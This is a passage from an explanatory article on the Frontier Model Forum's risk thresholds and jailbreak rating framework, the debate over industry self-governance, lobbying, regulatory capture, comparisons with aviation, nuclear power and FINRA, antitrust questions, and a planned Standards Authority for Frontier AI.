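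The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes several unsolved problems, including how to choose a baseline for comparison. The choice can decide the result, because a model that adds a lot to what people could do with a search engine may add very little to what they could do with last year's models. If companies keep moving the baseline forward, small increases in risk could add up to a large danger without any one looking serious. The members were also still developing standard ways to measure capabilities and to show that safeguards work. In the Forum's view, how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits was a question for wide public discussion.

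These reports are useful to anyone who wants to understand or criticise the frameworks, since they set out methods that companies might otherwise have explained only piecemeal. But they have the same weakness as the 2023 paper on red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when the reports discuss what developers do, they refer mainly to its own members. The reports describe those practices without making them a minimum standard, so a company could follow the guidance closely and still set its thresholds too high.

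The Forum moved closer to a common rule in May 2025, when it published a brief on an emerging consensus about one core threshold for biological risk. But reaching the threshold meant only that a model "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards".

In November 2026 the Forum released a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It is meant to let developers and security researchers compare such jailbreaks consistently and deal with the most dangerous ones first. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four scoring categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

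## The dispute over industry self-governance

Critics objected to the Forum for several reasons on the day the companies announced it. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that regulation "needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people and can constrain the companies.

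The founders could reply that they had never proposed to replace governments. On the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page, they wrote that they would build on the work of the US, the UK, the EU and others. But a voluntary body that supports governments can still weaken the case for a law, because legislators may feel less urgency about a problem that companies appear to be handling. It is hard to tell whether the Forum had this effect. Congress had still not agreed on rules for frontier AI by autumn 2026, but it was already moving slowly before the Forum existed.

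Bender also argued that the fear that machines "will come alive and take over" distracts people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work. But the Forum has worked mostly on people's misuse of AI, some of which is already happening. Meserole told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in their operations, and that unskilled criminals were profiting from AI-generated ransomware. Bender listed different harms, however, and her objection has force if lawmakers mistake the Forum's short list of risks for a complete one.

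Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Even if Bender got the law she wanted, the companies might shape it. The founders' promise to support governments does not address this concern, because an industry would also capture governments by cooperating closely with them.

In the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) suggested that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. But he did not think lawmakers should shun the Forum. He said they would always know less than the companies about how the models worked, so they would have to use the Forum's expertise, and he held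 them responsible for preventing undue influence.

The Forum also disappointed some people who shared its concerns. In online discussion of the October 2023 announcement, one person who had been excited about the Forum complained that the red teaming paper contained neither commitments nor best practices, but expected the AI Safety Fund to do some good. Another recalled that some early supporters of the Partnership on AI had hoped it would help companies cooperate on alignment, but that it had drifted towards social questions. A third replied that the Partnership had just published guidance on testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum has not drifted in that way, but it still sets no minimum standard for its members' models, so the complaint about commitments has held up better.

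### Does the Forum lobby?

The Frontier Model Forum says that it does not engage in lobbying. US tax law allows business associations to lobby, so the Forum chose this restriction for itself. It has nevertheless sent a series of written comments to US agencies:

- In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), it praised the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models.
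- In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF US AISI Chem Bio RFI Response* (2024), it gave the institute its early views on chemical and biological risks.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) went to the White House science office, which was preparing a national AI Action Plan.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) concerned a standard for testing and evaluating AI systems.
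- In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), it welcomed voluntary guidelines on the security of AI agents.

Four of these deal with technical questions. The response on the Action Plan is harder to distinguish from lobbying, because the plan would set out the government's political priorities for AI.

Meserole's testimony raises the same difficulty. He told the subcommittee that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". Yet his advice to strengthen existing information-sharing channels before creating new ones favoured the Forum, which runs an existing channel. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information they volunteer to the government. He argued that no effort to protect critical infrastructure would work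 unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation, which costs the Forum's members money.

This may all be good advice, since existing channels are quicker to expand than new ones are to build. Meserole did not ask Congress to pass or reject any bill, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main US law on the subject, exempts testimony to congressional committees and replies to an agency's published request for comments. On the public record, the Forum has kept to its policy in the legal sense, although it does lobby in Fagan's broader sense. The policy does not stop the member companies from lobbying for themselves.

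### Research on regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how AI companies influence US policy, using 17 interviews with policy experts conducted in January and February 2024. The paper defines regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades a government to pass a law in the public interest has not captured it. The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest requires, and the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

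The experts came from government, universities and civil society, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways in which industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The answers they gave most often were:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
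| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. In public debate, people often accuse large AI companies of seeking strict rules that would keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was a significant concern. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

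These figures measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy, and the interviews took place when the Forum had done very little. Still, the interviews help identify where its influence would lie. One expert called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to industry. Producing consensus is much of the Forum's work, and in its comments on the testing standard it offered the government the consensus it had developed.

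Wei and colleagues pointed out that agenda-setting is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. A regulator does little harm by adopting the Forum's definition of red teaming, as Ofcom did. The danger would be greater if regulators also adopted the companies' view of how much risk is acceptable. Wei and colleagues recommended guarding against capture with more technical expertise in government and civil society and funding that does not depend on the industry. Outsiders with both could check the Forum's advice instead of having to accept or ignore it.

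### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Voluntary cooperation has improved safety in other dangerous industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, drew eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, using sources such as incident statistics and case histories. They concluded that voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing frontier AI. They addressed five of their recommendations to industry groups, including the Forum, and two to national regulators.

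The best-known nuclear example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US power companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Thomas (2026) noted in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that direct regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent that accident. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect and rate each plant. The ratings are confidential, but the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant if the industry's own pressure fails.

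In US aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Airlines, manufacturers and unions also work with the regulator in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studies the causes of accidents and agrees on ways to prevent them.

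Several conditions helped these schemes to work, and the Forum has only some of them:

| Condition | Aviation and nuclear power | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest in safety | An accident at one company damages trust in the others | Similar, but members also race to release better models |
| Confidential sharing | Established systems for reporting problems | Voluntary agreement since March 2025 |
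| Wide participation | Every operator of a US nuclear power plant belongs to INPO | Six American companies |
| Inspection | INPO teams visit the plants | None |
| Government backing | Regulators can ground aircraft and close plants | No federal regulator with comparable powers over frontier AI |
| Measurable results | Long records of accidents and near misses | No published figures |

The most serious difference is the lack of a regulator. INPO and the aviation schemes supplement compulsory rules, so their success is weak evidence that a voluntary body can work without them. Competition is another difference. In 1979 most US power companies were regional monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless rival. An AI company that delays a model for more tests might lose customers to a less careful competitor.

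### FINRA and the case for binding rules

Thomas argues that this competition is the main obstacle to AI safety. He cites Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee for new models. The company said it did so because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes binding rules for its members under government supervision.

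The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines firms, investigates suspected violations and can fine, suspend or permanently ban firms. Firms can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

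Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" and identifies three things it lacks:

- *Statutory authority.* FINRA's powers rest on a law, so it can punish a firm that breaks its rules. The Forum publishes guidance that its members are free to ignore.
- *Mandatory membership.* A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. AI companies can stay out of the Forum, and Thomas names Elon Musk's xAI as the one major frontier developer that had done so.
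- *Government oversight.* The SEC approves FINRA's rules and requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry. No agency reviews the Forum's guidance, and every member of its operating board works for a member company.

Under Thomas's proposal, Congress would create an agency to supervise the Forum and would require frontier developers to join. If a new model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the Forum failed to act. At present, the developer would apply its own framework and make its own decision.

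Because the rules would apply to every US developer, following them would not put any of them at a disadvantage to a US rival. The rules would not bind foreign developers in the same way unless Congress made compliance a condition of selling in the United States.

Self-regulatory organisations have failed before. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards. FINRA also failed to stop Bernie Madoff's fraud and later set up an office for whistleblowers.

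Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. They would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, but each would have much more power over the body. He proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The body would also need far more money than the Forum has. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, more than 400 times the Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025.

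Some alternatives would give companies less control. Under a California bill, SB-813, a state commission would license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety, and companies that passed could gain some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that the companies would have no direct role in setting the standards, so the rules would lack their knowledge, and that risky developers could opt out. People worried about capture might see the companies' absence as an advantage. The dispute is largely about whether outsiders can learn enough about frontier models to write good rules without the companies.

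### Competition law

Some people worry that AI companies might cooperate too closely. US antitrust law restricts agreements that reduce competition, and a good motive is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. A warning about a new jailbreak lets each developer fix its own model and has little effect on competition. An agreement to delay releases would be much riskier, because it would keep products from customers. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

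The Forum's critics want it to set firm rules, but rivals take a greater legal risk when they impose such rules on each other than when they exchange advice. The guidance Meserole requested would clarify what companies may share. Thomas's proposal goes further by having Congress authorise the companies to set common standards, as it has for FINRA's members.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

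Three of the Forum's founders have since begun planning a separate body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation, modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

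The companies first wanted federal oversight. The Chinese-language article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Advance AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026) summarised The Information's account of why that effort stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, opposed it. After the effort stalled, officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) noted that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body.

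On 24 September The Information reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li describes four planned tasks:

1. Supporting tests by third parties before a model's release.
2. Setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Specifying how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
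4. Certifying independent auditors.

These tasks are more concrete than the Forum's mandates, and certified auditors could provide some of the outside inspection that the Forum lacks. But the planners had not decided who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would share that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that nobody had defined its enforcement powers.

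The plan copies FINRA's structure but not the law that makes it work. As reported, the authority would lack the same three features that Thomas found missing from the Forum. A company that disliked a ruling could leave, unless customers, insurers or investors insisted on the authority's approval.

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to letting those companies write them. Li reported a related worry that the authority could raise barriers for competitors, especially developers of open models. Thomas thinks this danger is small at the frontier, where companies already spend billions of dollars on computing power. The danger would grow if the authority's standards spread to smaller developers who had no part in writing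 them.

None of these reports gives the Forum a role in the new authority. The authority's founders may have wanted a body with more power to test and evaluate models. Meta's opposition may also have led them to create a new body, since Meta has a seat on the Forum's operating board. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.
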